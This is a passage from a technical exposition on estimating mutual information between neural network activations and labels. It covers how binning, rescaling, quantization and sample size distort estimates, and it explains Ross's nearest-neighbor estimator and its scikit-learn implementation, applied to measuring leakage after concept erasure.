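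Lorenzen and colleagues also retrained both kinds of network and binned the activations with 30, 100 and 256 bins. Estimates of input and label information both rose with the number of bins. In the tanh network, the two phases remained visible wherever the layers could still be told apart. In the ReLU network, the estimates with 100 bins again showed no compression, but with 30 bins the estimated label information rose from one layer to a later one, which the data processing inequality forbids for the true values. This happens because each layer is binned separately. A later layer is a function of the exact activations before it, but not of their bin numbers, so its bins can contain label information that was lost in the earlier bins.

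Calculating the information exactly in networks with quantized activations avoids this problem. When Lorenzen and colleagues did this on the same task, they found compression in the last hidden layer of the tanh network but in no hidden layer of the ReLU network.

### Bins as a measure of clustering

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, studied networks with noise added to their activations, which makes input information finite. In these networks, compression occurred because activation vectors for inputs of the same class clustered more tightly during training. They concluded that the earlier binned estimates had been measuring the same clustering. According to *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), they also observed compression with ReLU and linear activations, and found that bin size strongly influenced the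 estimated input information.

Geiger's review develops this into a geometric account, in which a binned estimate measures how widely the activations spread relative to the bin width. For example, suppose a dataset has 512 points in four equally common classes, each forming a cluster. The estimated label information is zero if the bins are so wide that all four clusters fall into one, and it reaches its maximum, H(Z) = log 4 ≈ 1.386 nats, if the bins are so narrow that each point has its own.

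At an intermediate bin width, each cluster fills one bin. Label information is then also 1.386 nats, this time because the bins separate the classes. Input information distinguishes this case from the one with very narrow bins. It is log 4 when each cluster has its own bin and log 512, or 6.24 nats, when each point does. When input information is close to log N, the label information may therefore be meaningless.

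The geometric account also explains why the original plots begin with a rise in input information. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (Nothnagel and Geiger, 2026) suggests that networks start with small random weights, so their early activations are small and occupy few bins. In networks whose hidden units can only be on or off, the size of the number entering a unit does not matter. The paper's plotted examples of such networks have their highest input information at the first epoch.

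### Rescaling a layer

With fixed-width bins, scaling up a layer's activations has the same effect as narrowing the bins, because the bin that an activation x falls into depends only on the ratio of x to the bin width. If an edit halves the activations and a researcher keeps the same bins, the effect is the same as doubling the bin width.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby chose mutual information partly because invertible transformations leave it unchanged, but estimates made with fixed bins lack this property. For example, a ReLU network computes the same function after the weights and biases that feed a hidden layer are halved and the weights that lead out of it are doubled. The true information in that layer also stays the same, but the binned estimate generally changes. Saxe and colleagues make the same point with linear networks and added noise.

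Real layers change scale a great deal during training. Basirat, Geiger and Roth (2021), in *A Geometric Perspective on Information Plane Analysis*, trained networks on MNIST with one hidden layer of only two units, so that they could plot its activations directly. With a penalty on large weights, the region covered by the activations shrank from about 47 × 69 to about 7 × 7. Their fixed bins were 0.5 wide, so the number of cells in that region fell from roughly 13,000 to about 200. The estimated input information cannot exceed the log of the number of cells or the log of the number of test images, which was 10,000, so its maximum dropped from 9.2 nats to 5.3. Without the penalty, the region grew from about 45 × 36 to about 88 × 116. Accuracy was almost the same in both cases, at 96.6% with the penalty and 96.4% without it.

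The same problem affects comparisons of leakage before and after erasure. In the running example, class 0 is on [−1, 1] and class 1 is on [−2, 2]. Suppose the data are unlimited and the bins have edges at every integer. The table compares the leakage these bins capture after several edits with the true leakage, in nats.

| Edit | Binned information | True leakage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.216 | 0.216 |
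| Multiply by 0.8 | 0.152 | 0.216 |
| Multiply by 0.5 | 0 | 0.216 |
| Multiply by 1.5 | 0.144 | 0.216 |
| Fold the outer parts inward | 0 | 0 |

After halving, class 0 occupies [−0.5, 0.5] and class 1 occupies [−1, 1]. Only the two bins on either side of zero contain data, and each class divides equally between them, so the estimate is zero. Halving erases no information, since doubling the values would undo it. Yet these bins give the same estimate for the fold described earlier, which removes all the leakage.

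Stretching the data by a factor of 1.5 also lowers the estimate, because the points where the class proportions change move from the edges of bins to their middles. With finite data, a large enough stretch instead inflates the estimate through sampling bias. Multiplying the values of 10,000 samples by 250 spreads them over 1,000 of these bins and raises the average estimate to 0.241 nats.

Linear erasers routinely shrink coordinates. LEACE cannot increase any coordinate's variance, and it reduces the variance of every coordinate correlated with what it removes. Part of a drop in estimates that use fixed-width bins may therefore come from the smaller spread alone. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, computed separately before and after the edit, removes the effect of a pure rescaling.

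### Bins that adapt to the activations

Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that using a single binning range for the ReLU network was a mistake. The largest activation can differ by a factor of 100 between layers and epochs. With 100 bins covering the largest range, activations below a hundredth of the maximum all fall into the lowest bin. If all of a layer's activations are that small, its estimated information is zero, whatever the layer encodes.

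Their method chooses new bin edges for each layer at each epoch so that every bin contains the same number of distinct activation values. All units in the layer share these edges. As before, the list of the units' bin numbers serves as one discrete variable.

They applied this method to the same 4,096-input task, with 50 initializations for each activation function. In the ReLU networks, input information fell early in some, rose in others, and hardly changed in others. The average over all 50 was nearly flat. Some other functions that do not saturate in both directions, including ELU and Swish, showed compression on average, though less than tanh. These results support the finding that ReLU networks need not compress, but contradict the broader claim that compression requires a function that saturates in both directions.

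Equal-count bins fix the problem of overall scale because their edges move with the data. If an edit multiplies the whole layer by a positive constant, every activation stays in its bin. In the running example, eight equal-count bins capture 0.216 nats before the edit and after any of the rescalings in the table, and zero after the fold. Bins that adapt to the scale still reveal a real collapse. Basirat and colleagues used a different kind of adaptive bin, dividing each coordinate's range into ten equal widths. When they penalized large weights so heavily that accuracy fell to 11%, roughly chance for ten digits, the last two hidden layers had zero input information under both fixed and adaptive bins.

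Binning can allow a fair comparison and still misestimate the amount of information. With four equal-count bins, the estimate for the running example stays at 0.057 nats under any rescaling. Researchers who used these bins would correctly conclude that halving the activations removes no information, but would estimate the leakage at about a quarter of its true value.

Sharing edges across a layer is also a problem when an edit affects some coordinates more than others, as erasure usually does. If an edit halves only one coordinate of a large layer, the edges barely move, so that coordinate spreads over fewer bins, just as it would with fixed bins. Choosing the edges separately for each coordinate avoids this, but if those edges depend on the range, a single outlier can make the bins too wide. In the running example, bins a tenth of the range wide capture 0.173 nats. One stray activation of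 20 widens them from 0.4 to 2.2. If the edges lie at multiples of the width, all the other samples then fall into two bins that meet at zero and carry no information about the label.

Even with separate equal-count bins for each coordinate, rotating the data can change the estimate, although rotation is invertible and so leaves the true information unchanged. For example, if two coordinates are independent standard normals and the label is the sign of the first, two equal-count bins per coordinate form four cells that determine the label completely, and the estimate is 0.693 nats. After a 45-degree rotation, the boundary between the classes cuts diagonally through two of the cells, each of which then contains equal numbers of both classes, and the estimate falls to 0.347 nats. An edit that mixes coordinates can therefore appear to remove half the information even though it removes none.

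Adaptive bins do not reduce the number of cells. Ten units with 30 bins each give about 6 × 10^14 cells, wherever a researcher places the edges. In the experiments on all 4,096 inputs, having so many cells moves the estimated label information toward its true value, because those inputs are the entire population. With a sample of activations from a language model, it causes the saturation at H(Z) described earlier. Chelombiev and colleagues acknowledge that they did not derive their estimator rigorously and tested it only on small networks.

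Bins that adapt to the scale of the activations can also register differences too small for any later layer to use. Projecting out a direction would leave every input with the same value along it in exact arithmetic, but on a computer small rounding errors remain. Fixed bins of ordinary width put all of these errors in one bin, or in two if an edge falls among them. Equal-count bins spread them across all the bins, and if the errors differ systematically between classes, the estimate rises above zero. This is real leakage by the definition of mutual information, which does not depend on how small the differences are.

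## Quantized activations and exact counting

Activations on a computer are always discrete, because every number format has finitely many values. A researcher could therefore treat each distinct activation vector as one value of a discrete variable and count how often it occurs with each label, without choosing a bin width. Whether the result is correct depends on where the rounding happens and on whether the data include every input the network could receive.

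### Rounding in the model and rounding in the measurement

*Quantization* rounds activations to a finite set of values as the model runs, which changes how much information they carry to later layers. Binning groups the exact activations after the model has run, so it affects only how much information the researcher measures.

Suppose every x in the running example is rounded to the nearest integer. Class 0 is then twice as common as class 1 among the zeros, the classes are equally common at −1 and 1, and only class 1 occurs at −2 and 2. The rounded values contain 0.108 nats of information about the label, half of the original 0.216. If the model does the rounding, the leakage is 0.108 nats, and no later layer can recover the rest. If only the researcher rounds, the leakage is still 0.216 nats, so the estimate is half the true value.

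A file of saved activations does not always show whether values were rounded in the model or only when they were saved. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) points out that storing values in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, does not mean that the model computed every intermediate result at that precision. Some software rounds between operations, while other software keeps the intermediate result in 32 bits. If the next operation receives the 32-bit value and the researcher saves a 16-bit copy, only the copy is rounded, and the model may contain more information than the file.

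### Exact information in quantized networks

Lorenzen and colleagues used quantization to revisit the dispute over compression without bins. Their method, *quantization-aware training*, rounds activations while the network learns, so that the weights adapt to the rounding. The software tracks the smallest and largest activation in each layer during an epoch and maps every activation to one of 2^b equally spaced values in that range, where b is the number of bits. Only the forward pass uses rounded values, and the gradients keep their full precision.

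They trained 50 tanh networks and 50 ReLU networks with 8-bit activations (256 values per unit) on the task with 4,096 possible inputs. They then counted each layer's states over all of those inputs to get the true mutual information.

In both the tanh and ReLU networks, the output layer first gained label information and later lost input information. The last hidden tanh layer was the only hidden layer that compressed, and it had already lost a little information partway through its fitting phase. Values in the earlier tanh layers stayed high and nearly constant throughout. In the last hidden ReLU layer, input information rose slightly after about 1,800 epochs.

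These results closely resemble those from ordinary networks whose activations Lorenzen and colleagues sorted into 256 bins afterwards. The compression in tanh networks was therefore not purely an artifact of binning.

Layers lost almost no information at 32 bits, but at 4 bits, or 16 values per unit, more layers lost some, and the results looked like those from coarse binning. The 4-bit networks also fitted the data less well, from which Lorenzen and colleagues infer that coarse binning leaves out information the network needs. But they describe the drop in accuracy as slight, so the network apparently needed little of the information lost at 4 bits.

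On MNIST, they obtained informative curves from a network that narrowed to two hidden units and reached about 90% accuracy. Networks that narrowed less reached about 95% or more, but almost all their layers kept the maximum information about the input throughout training, even with 8-bit activations.

### How many binary units a sample supports

The MNIST images are only a sample of all possible handwritten digits, so counting states over them involves sampling error, which Lorenzen and colleagues do not discuss. Nothnagel and Geiger object that eight units with 8 bits each have 2^64 possible patterns, about 10^19, and that a reliable estimate would need roughly 10^35 samples. They regard estimates of input information near log N as a sign of saturation. Their objection to the MNIST results is fair, but it does not apply to the task with 4,096 inputs, where log N can be the true value.

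To test how sample size limits entropy estimates, Nothnagel and Geiger generated vectors of up to 20 independent binary units and estimated their entropy from 1,000 samples. The estimates began to fall below the true entropy at seven or eight units. They leveled off at log₂ 1,000, which is about 10 bits or 6.91 nats, while the true entropy kept growing in proportion to the number of units. They estimate that about 800 samples are enough for seven units and 10,000 for ten.

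These limits are based on *Minimax rates of entropy estimation on large alphabets via best polynomial approximation* (Wu and Yang, 2014). For a variable with m possible values, the worst-case error of plug-in entropy is within a constant factor of the best achievable once N reaches the order of m²/(log m)². With base-2 logarithms and constants ignored, that is about 1,000 samples for eight units and 10,500 for ten. The criterion is relative to other estimators, so meeting it does not guarantee any particular accuracy.

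These sample sizes are often too small for measuring leakage. With ten units and 10,000 samples, the estimated entropy of the pattern is too low by up to 1,023/20,000, or 0.051 nats, which is less than 1% of the maximum of 6.93 nats. But by Bâ's bias formula, (B − 1)(K − 1)/(2N), the estimated information about a binary label is too high by the same 0.051 nats if every pattern can occur with both labels. This is 7% of the label entropy and could easily exceed the leakage that remains after erasure. Without a correction, it would take about 510,000 samples to lower the bias to 0.001 nats.

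### When every sample has its own pattern

With more units, the two estimates err in opposite directions. The table gives their average values, in nats, for 1,000 samples of independent binary units, each on half the time. Coin flips decide the labels, so the true label information is zero in every row.

| Units | Possible patterns | True entropy of pattern | Estimated entropy | Estimated label information |
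|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 3.47 | 3.45 | 0.02 |
| 7 | 128 | 4.85 | 4.79 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 6.93 | 6.35 | 0.44 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 10.40 | 6.89 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 13.86 | 6.91 | 0.69 |

Once every sample has its own pattern, counting saturates, as a histogram does with one sample per bin. The estimated label information then equals the observed label entropy, Ĥ(Z), whether the labels are real or shuffled, so calculating it exactly from the sample does not make it exact for the population.

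Real units are rarely independent, so the number of units can overstate the problem. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) records which ReLU units are on for each input, which gives a discrete pattern without binning. It recommends reporting *occupancy*, the number of distinct patterns in the data divided by the number of samples. In networks with three layers of seven units, 10,000 MNIST images, each reduced to ten coordinates, produced only about 1,200 of the 2 million possible patterns, an occupancy of 0.12. With 50 units per layer, occupancy was 0.998.

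For a binary label, the bias formula gives a false leakage, in nats, of about half the occupancy when occupancy is low and both labels can occur with every pattern. An occupancy of 0.12 thus gives about 0.06 nats of false leakage. Detecting a true leakage of 0.001 nats would require an occupancy well below 0.002 or a correction for the bias.

As with sparsely filled histograms, corrections stop working when occupancy approaches 1. Above 0.9 occupancy, the Miller–Madow correction gave an average estimate of −1.7 nats. Three more elaborate corrections gave averages within 0.05 nats of the label entropy, almost the same as the uncorrected estimate. Agreement between training runs does not show that the estimates are accurate either, since the standard deviation across five runs was about 0.10 nats where occupancy was below 0.05 but only 0.001 nats where it was above 0.9.

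Merging patterns can lower occupancy. The same paper merges patterns for which the network applies nearly the same linear map to its input. This merging cannot increase the true label information. It brought the estimate below the label entropy in networks with 15 units per layer but had almost no effect in networks with 50, where nearly every pattern had a different map.

A high estimate can also be correct even when the network has learned nothing about the label. In the paper, networks with three layers of 25 units were trained on a two-dimensional task with seven classes, with randomly permuted training labels. They classified only 15.9% of test points correctly, yet the estimated information about the true labels was 1.69 nats out of a possible 1.83. The estimate was only slightly higher, at 1.76 nats, for networks trained on the correct labels. Most of this information is probably real,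 because a detailed on–off pattern shows roughly where an input lies, and nearby inputs usually share a class.

Lorenzen and colleagues saw something similar when they first trained their quantized networks on shuffled labels. The hidden layers' information about the true labels rose, but accuracy did not. Leakage measures what an observer could learn from the activations, whether or not the network learned to use that information. A researcher checking for counting errors should therefore shuffle the labels when measuring, not when training.

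### Why single activations tie and whole vectors rarely do

Storing activations in low precision gives many samples exactly the same value in a coordinate. bfloat16 stores a sign, an exponent and seven fraction bits, so it has 2^7 = 128 values between successive powers of two. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) calls bfloat16 the de facto standard for training language models in mixed precision. The alternative 16-bit format, FP16, has 1,024 values in the same interval but covers a much smaller range.

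Storing 10,000 samples from the running example in bfloat16 leaves only about 1,600 distinct values. The rounding removes almost none of the leakage, because only the stored values −1 and 1 combine inputs from regions with different class proportions. But counting every stored value separately gives an average estimate of roughly 0.3 nats instead of 0.216, because the number format acts as a histogram with far too many bins. In 32-bit storage, nearly every sample has its own value and the estimate rises to about 0.69 nats, so the result of exact counting depends mainly on the number format.

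Two whole activation vectors tie only if all of their thousands of coordinates match. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in exact arithmetic, different prompts almost surely produce different vectors at the last token. The distance between two prompts' vectors is a smooth function of the model's weights and is zero only on a set of weights with zero volume. Random initialization almost surely avoids that set, and gradient descent does not lead into it.

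They also compared the vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in six language models and found no ties. They still found no ties when the weights were stored in 4 or 8 bits in the models they tested, but the activations can still take many values under that kind of quantization.

Rounding the activations is a more direct test. For models running in bfloat16, *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) found no two prompts with identical activation vectors, even after rounding every coordinate to 8 bits. At 4 bits, 1,713 pairs of prompts had identical vectors in one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in its deeper layers.

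The rounding step in this test was a fixed fraction of the largest activation in the layer. At 4 bits, every coordinate smaller than a fifteenth of that maximum became zero, so a single extreme activation could erase differences in all the other coordinates. Without coarse rounding, counting whole vectors from a language model gives a mutual information estimate of Ĥ(Z) for any label. This is correct if the text fully determines the label, since the vector in principle identifies the text. But the estimate would also be Ĥ(Z) for labels assigned by coin flip, whose true mutual information with the vectors is zero.

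### Exact zeros

ReLUs output exact zeros, which create ties at any precision and can make whole vectors identical in small networks. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* describes five networks, trained on breast cancer data, in which between 23% and 78% of the 114 test samples shared one vector in the last hidden layer. For all of those samples, every unit in an earlier layer was off, so the later layers received no information about how they differed. In four of the networks, nearly all the tied samples belonged to the same class. Counting handles such ties easily, but they can badly distort nearest-neighbor estimates.

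Sparse autoencoders, which re-express an activation vector as a combination of many learned features, also produce mostly zeros, because only a few features are active for any input. For a single feature X, let S be 1 when the feature is active and 0 when it is zero. Since X determines S, and X is constant when S is 0, the leakage splits exactly into two parts:

I(X;Z) = I(S;Z) + P(S = 1) × I(X;Z | S = 1)

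The first part needs only a table of counts with two columns. Suppose two classes are equally common, and the feature is active for 1% of inputs in class 0 and 3% in class 1. Knowing whether the feature is active provides 0.0027 nats of information about the class. Estimating this from 10,000 samples gives a bias of only 0.00005 nats.

The second part depends on the feature's continuous activation strength, but the label entropy among active inputs limits its size. The feature is active for 2% of inputs, and three quarters of those belong to class 1, so their label entropy is 0.562 nats. The second part is therefore at most 0.02 × 0.562 = 0.0112 nats, and the total leakage is between 0.0027 and 0.0139 nats.

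Erasure can destroy these ties. To remove a direction, a linear eraser such as LEACE computes one weighted sum of all coordinates and subtracts a multiple of it from each. A coordinate that was zero for most inputs then takes a slightly different value for each of them, unless its multiple is zero. Because the coordinate now depends on the others, it can contain more information about the label than before, although the vector as a whole cannot. The split into zero and nonzero values no longer works on the erased data, so a comparison before and after erasure needs an estimator that handles both ties and continuous values.

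## Ross's nearest-neighbor estimator for discrete labels

Nearest-neighbor estimators replace a histogram's fixed bins with a neighborhood around each sample, just large enough to contain a set number of other samples. The neighborhoods are smaller where the data are denser. In 2014, Ross adapted this approach to a continuous X and a discrete label Z. The method assumes that no two activation vectors are identical, so the exact zeros of a ReLU need separate treatment.

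### Density from the distance to a neighbor

The approach goes back to Kozachenko and Leonenko, who used neighbor distances in 1987 to estimate differential entropy. This entropy is minus the average of log f(x), where f is the probability density, so it can be estimated from the log density estimated at each sample. Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger give the derivation for any number of neighbors in *Estimating Mutual Information*.

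Let ρ be the distance from a sample x to its kth nearest neighbor among the other N − 1 samples, and let P be the probability that a new sample falls within distance ρ of x.

1. The average of log P does not depend on the density. Each of the other samples has its own probability of this kind, the chance that a new sample would land closer to x than it does. For any continuous X, these N − 1 probabilities behave like independent random numbers between 0 and 1, and P is the kth smallest. It follows that E[log P] = ψ(k) − ψ(N).
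2. If the density is constant throughout the ball of radius ρ, then P = f(x) c ρ^d, where d is the number of coordinates and c is the volume of a ball of radius 1.
3. Combining the two gives the estimate log f(x) ≈ ψ(k) − ψ(N) − log(c ρ^d).

Here ψ is the digamma function. It starts at ψ(1) ≈ −0.577, rises by 1/n from n to n + 1, and is close to log n − 1/(2n) for large n. ψ appears because the mean of P is k/N, but the mean of log P is lower than log(k/N), by about 0.577 nats when k = 1.

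Kozachenko and Leonenko used only the nearest neighbor. *Statistical estimation of the Shannon entropy* (2018) gives their formula as

h(X) ≈ d log ρ̄ + log c + 0.577 + log(N − 1)

where ρ̄ is the geometric mean of the nearest-neighbor distances. The later version differs at k = 1 only in having ψ(N) in place of log(N − 1), a change of about 1/(2N).

The second step is the only approximation. It fails where the density changes within the ball, most obviously at the edge of a distribution, where part of the ball contains no probability. *Analysis of k-Nearest Neighbor Distances with Application to Entropy Estimation* (2016) points out that the estimator does not correct for edges.

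### From two densities to one formula

Mutual information is the average of log f_z(x) − log f(x), and Ross estimates both terms with the neighbor formula.

For the class density, find the kth nearest neighbor of x among the samples with the same label, and call its distance ρ. The class has N_z samples, so

log f_z(x) ≈ ψ(k) − ψ(N_z) − log(c ρ^d)

For the overall density, keep the same ρ and count the samples of any class within that distance, leaving out x itself but including the neighbor. Call this count m. The neighbor that was kth within the class is mth in the whole dataset, so

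log f(x) ≈ ψ(m) − ψ(N) − log(c ρ^d)

The volume terms cancel when the second line is subtracted from the first, and the contribution of x is

ξ = ψ(N) − ψ(N_z) + ψ(k) − ψ(m)

The estimate Î is the average of ξ over all N samples.

With logarithms in place of digammas, ξ would be the logarithm of N k / (N_z m), the same ratio a histogram uses for a bin with m samples, k of them from the class. The digammas matter because k and m are small. If k = 3, the two classes are equally common, and the label is unrelated to X, the logarithm version averages about 0.08 nats however large the sample, while the digamma version averages zero.

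### An example with eight samples

Suppose class A has samples at 0.0, 0.3, 1.0 and 1.2, and class B has samples at 0.5, 2.0, 2.3 and 2.9. With k = 1, N = 8 and N_z = 4, the first two terms of ξ come to ψ(8) − ψ(4) = 0.760 for every sample, and only m varies between samples.

| Sample | Class | Distance to nearest sample of same class | m | ξ (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | A | 0.3 | 1 | 0.760 |
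| 0.3 | A | 0.3 | 2 | −0.240 |
| 1.0 | A | 0.2 | 1 | 0.760 |
| 1.2 | A | 0.2 | 1 | 0.760 |
| 0.5 | B | 1.5 | 5 | −1.324 |
| 2.0 | B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.760 |
| 2.3 | B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.760 |
| 2.9 | B | 0.6 | 1 | 0.760 |

The average is 0.374 nats. Six of the eight samples have a neighbor of their own class closer than any sample of the other class. The B sample at 0.5, which lies among the A samples, causes both exceptions. Its nearest B neighbor is 1.5 away, and all four A samples are within that radius, so its m is 5, which lowers the average by 0.260 nats. It also lies within the radius of the A sample at 0.3, which raises that sample's m from 1 to 2 and lowers the average by another 0.125 nats.

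If the stray sample were at 3.4 instead, every m would be 1 and the estimate would be 0.760 nats, which is more than the maximum for a binary label, log 2 or 0.693 nats. Whenever every m equals k, the estimate is ψ(N) minus the average of ψ(N_z), which is close to the Miller–Madow estimate of the label entropy, Ĥ(Z) + (K − 1)/(2N). A small excess over the observed label entropy, Ĥ(Z), is therefore normal when the classes are well separated.

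With k = 2, the original eight samples give 0.245 nats instead of 0.374. Eight samples are far too few for a reliable estimate.

### Why both densities use one radius

Kraskov and colleagues introduced the shared radius, for pairs of continuous variables, so that the errors in the density estimates would largely cancel. The formula for log f(x) would also work with the kth neighbor in the whole dataset, but that neighbor is usually closer than the kth neighbor in the class, so the two densities would be averages over balls of different sizes, with different errors.

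In the running example, class 0 is uniform on [−1, 1] and class 1 on [−2, 2]. Suppose we draw 100 samples from each class and set k = 3. For a class 0 sample at 0.98, the true contribution to the mutual information is log(0.5/0.375) = 0.288 nats.

The third neighbor in class 0 is typically about 0.04 away. A ball of that radius extends past 1, where class 0 never occurs, so the average class density inside it is 0.375 instead of 0.5. The third neighbor in the whole dataset is typically about 0.02 away, and a ball of that radius does not reach the edge, so it gives the correct overall density of 0.375. With separate radii, the two estimates would therefore be equal and the contribution would be zero. Using the shared radius of 0.04 lowers the overall density estimate to 0.3125, which raises the contribution to log(0.375/0.3125) = 0.182 nats and removes almost two thirds of the error.

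The errors cancel completely where the densities of all the classes change in the same proportion. At ±2, for instance, the class 1 density and the overall density both drop to zero, so the edge causes no error in the estimated mutual information.

Kraskov and colleagues find the kth neighbor using the joint distance in both variables, then count the neighbors within that radius in each variable separately. If one variable is a label coded with numbers that are very far apart, the first of their two formulas becomes identical to Ross's. But with labels coded 0 and 1, the result depends on the scale of the activations. If every radius is greater than 1, samples with different labels count as neighbors in the label variable, and the estimate is exactly zero regardless of the leakage. Ross's estimator avoids this because it never measures a distance between labels.

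### Zero on average when nothing leaks

A histogram estimate of leakage is positive on average even when the label is independent of X. Kraskov and colleagues found in simulations that their estimator has no such bias. They conjectured, but did not prove, that this holds generally.

The proof is short for a discrete label. The radius ρ reaches the kth neighbor among the N_z samples of the class, so the log of the probability P inside it averages ψ(k) − ψ(N_z). The same neighbor is mth among all N samples, so log P averages ψ(m) − ψ(N) for each value of m. If the label is independent, every class has the same density, so P is the same probability in both cases and the two averages must agree. Therefore ψ(m) averages ψ(N) − ψ(N_z) + ψ(k), and ξ averages zero. This holds for any sample size and any number of coordinates, as long as every class has more than k samples and no distances tie.

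The argument also applies to shuffled labels. For a fixed set of activation vectors, the average estimate over all possible shuffles is exactly zero, so there is no chance-level bias to subtract. Shuffling still shows how widely the estimates scatter around zero.

An estimator that averages zero when there is no leakage must sometimes return negative values. True mutual information is never negative, but negative estimates are normal for a representation with little or no leakage. Many programs replace them with zero, which reintroduces an upward bias. If the estimates are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.005 nats, this replacement raises their average to 0.002 nats. That is small for one coordinate, but adding up the scores of 1,000 uninformative coordinates would give about 2 nats, almost three times the entropy of a balanced binary label. Negative values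 should therefore be kept until after any averaging.

### Tests against binning

Ross compared the estimator with equal-count binning on artificial data with known mutual information. The label had three values, with frequencies in the ratio 10:5:2, and X was a single coordinate. Within each class, X was uniformly distributed (a "square wave") in one set of tests and Gaussian in the other. Ross used 100 datasets of 400 samples and 100 of 10,000 for each shape.

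The neighbor estimator was accurate for both shapes with the same small values of k. The histogram was accurate only near the best number of samples per bin, which for 10,000 samples was about 100 for the square waves and about 600 for the Gaussians. The class frequencies and sample size were the same in both cases, so a researcher could not have worked out the best number from them. No single number of samples per bin beat the neighbor estimator on both shapes. The results for 400 samples were similar.

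Ross concluded that nearest neighbors should be the method of choice for estimating mutual information between a discrete and a continuous variable. The evidence is narrower than this wording suggests, because Ross tested only two kinds of distribution, both one-dimensional. Ross also wrote a version for vectors, but tested it only by checking that it gave the same results as the one-dimensional version.

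The histogram in the comparison was also a plug-in estimate with no bias correction. With 100 samples per bin, 10,000 samples fill 100 bins, and by the usual formula the sampling bias for three classes is up to (99 × 2)/20,000, or 0.0099 nats. Subtracting this bias would have improved the histogram estimate when bins held few samples. The comparison shows that the nearest-neighbor estimator is easier to tune than an uncorrected histogram, but not how it compares with a corrected one.

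Gao and colleagues provide some further evidence from a test with five equally common labels. The continuous variable was uniform on an interval of length 2 that started at the label's value, so neighboring classes overlapped by half. Their own neighbor estimator had a lower error than both fixed and adaptive partitions. They say that in large samples it reduces to Ross's estimator for a discrete variable and a single continuous one. This test, too, had only one continuous coordinate.

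### How many neighbors to use

A larger k makes the estimate less noisy but increases the coarse-graining error, because the neighborhoods are larger. Kraskov and colleagues found that the systematic error of their estimator depends mainly on the ratio k/N. They recommend k between 2 and 4 for most purposes, and Ross found that a small k worked well for discrete labels too.

In the running example, the coarse-graining error comes only from samples near −1 and 1, and is about −0.35 k/N. With 10,000 samples this gives the following errors, for a true leakage of 0.216 nats:

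| k | Approximate coarse-graining error (nats) |
|---|---|
| 3 | −0.0001 |
| 300 | −0.010 |
| 1,000 | −0.035 |

Chance variation between samples is at least 0.004 nats here, so the systematic error at k = 3 is negligible. A 30-bin histogram of the same data has a coarse-graining error of −0.0144 nats.

The advantage of a small k disappears when there is no leakage. With 10,000 samples, two equal classes and k = 3, the estimate for an unrelated label is typically a few thousandths of a nat above or below zero. A 30-bin histogram estimate has a standard deviation of only 0.0004 nats there, and its bias is known and easy to subtract. A small k is therefore a poor choice for deciding whether a tiny amount of information remains after erasure.

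Kraskov and colleagues depart from their usual advice when testing for independence and recommend a very large k, up to about N/2, because the systematic error vanishes if the variables are independent. With Ross's formula, k must stay below the size of the smallest class. But large neighborhoods can average away real leakage if the classes differ only in fine detail, so a near-zero result with a large k rules out only differences broad enough to survive the averaging. Running the estimator at several values of k shows whether the estimate depends on neighborhood size.

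Ross does not prove that the estimate converges to the true mutual information. Bulinski and Kozhevin (2018), in *Statistical Estimation of Conditional Shannon Entropy*, prove convergence for a reversed version of the method, which finds the k nearest neighbors of each sample in the whole dataset and counts how many share its label. Their estimate of H(Z|X) is the average of −log( (j + 1)/k ) over all samples, where j is that count. Subtracting this estimate from the label entropy gives the leakage.

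This version needs a large k. If the classes are completely separated, every j equals k and the true conditional entropy is zero, but the estimate is −log(1 + 1/k). That is −0.29 nats for k = 3 and −0.01 for k = 100. The proof therefore lets k grow in proportion to the sample size N raised to some power between 0 and 1. It also requires every class to have a positive density almost everywhere. Gaussian classes meet this condition, but the running example does not, because class 0 never occurs beyond ±1.

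### Distance and scale

With a single coordinate, multiplying every activation by a constant changes all distances by the same factor. Each sample keeps the same neighbors and the same m, so the estimate does not change. Halving the activations, which reduced a fixed-bin estimate from 0.216 nats to zero, has no effect here. Rotating a vector of activations has no effect either if the researcher uses ordinary Euclidean distance. (It can have one with the maximum norm, which defines distance as the largest difference in any coordinate.)

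Ross's formula allows any distance measure, since the volume of the ball cancels. With several coordinates, however, which samples count as neighbors depends on the coordinates' relative scales. Suppose the first coordinate lies between 0 and 1 for class 0 and between 2 and 3 for class 1, so that it determines the label. The second coordinate is noise, uniform between 0 and 10,000. With 1,000 samples, neighboring values of the noise are about 10 apart, while the first coordinate never differs by more than 3. The noise therefore almost entirely determines which samples are neighbors, and the estimate is close to zero. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation raises the estimate to about 0.69 nats, the correct value.

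Kraskov and colleagues suggest rescaling each coordinate to unit variance for this reason. This is a sensible default, but a coordinate that erasure has reduced to rounding error then contributes as much to the distances as one that had a large spread.

They also recommend transforming very skewed variables to make their distributions more even. This brings the density closer to constant within each neighborhood, and an invertible transformation leaves the true mutual information unchanged. For one heavily skewed pair of variables, their estimator failed on the raw values and gave excellent results on the logarithms.

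### The scikit-learn implementation

Many researchers use this estimator through *mutual_info_classif*, a function in the Python library scikit-learn. It takes a table of features and a discrete label, and returns an estimate in nats for each feature, using k = 3 by default. The R package *knnmi* (Gregor, Bulekova et al., 2024) includes the same method.

The code in scikit-learn's *_mutual_info.py* computes

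ψ(N) + average ψ(k) − average ψ(N_z) − average ψ(m)

which equals the average of ξ. It obtains m in a slightly different way, by making the radius a hair smaller than the distance to the kth neighbor and counting the sample itself. One sample drops out and another comes in, so the count is the same unless there are ties. The average over k is there because the code uses fewer neighbors for classes with too few members.

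Before the calculation, the code divides each continuous feature by its standard deviation. It then adds random noise to break ties. The noise is about ten billion times smaller than the feature's typical size, or ten billion times smaller than 1 if that size is below 1. The rescaling barely changes the result because each feature is scored separately, and a point's nearest neighbors along a single feature do not depend on that feature's scale.

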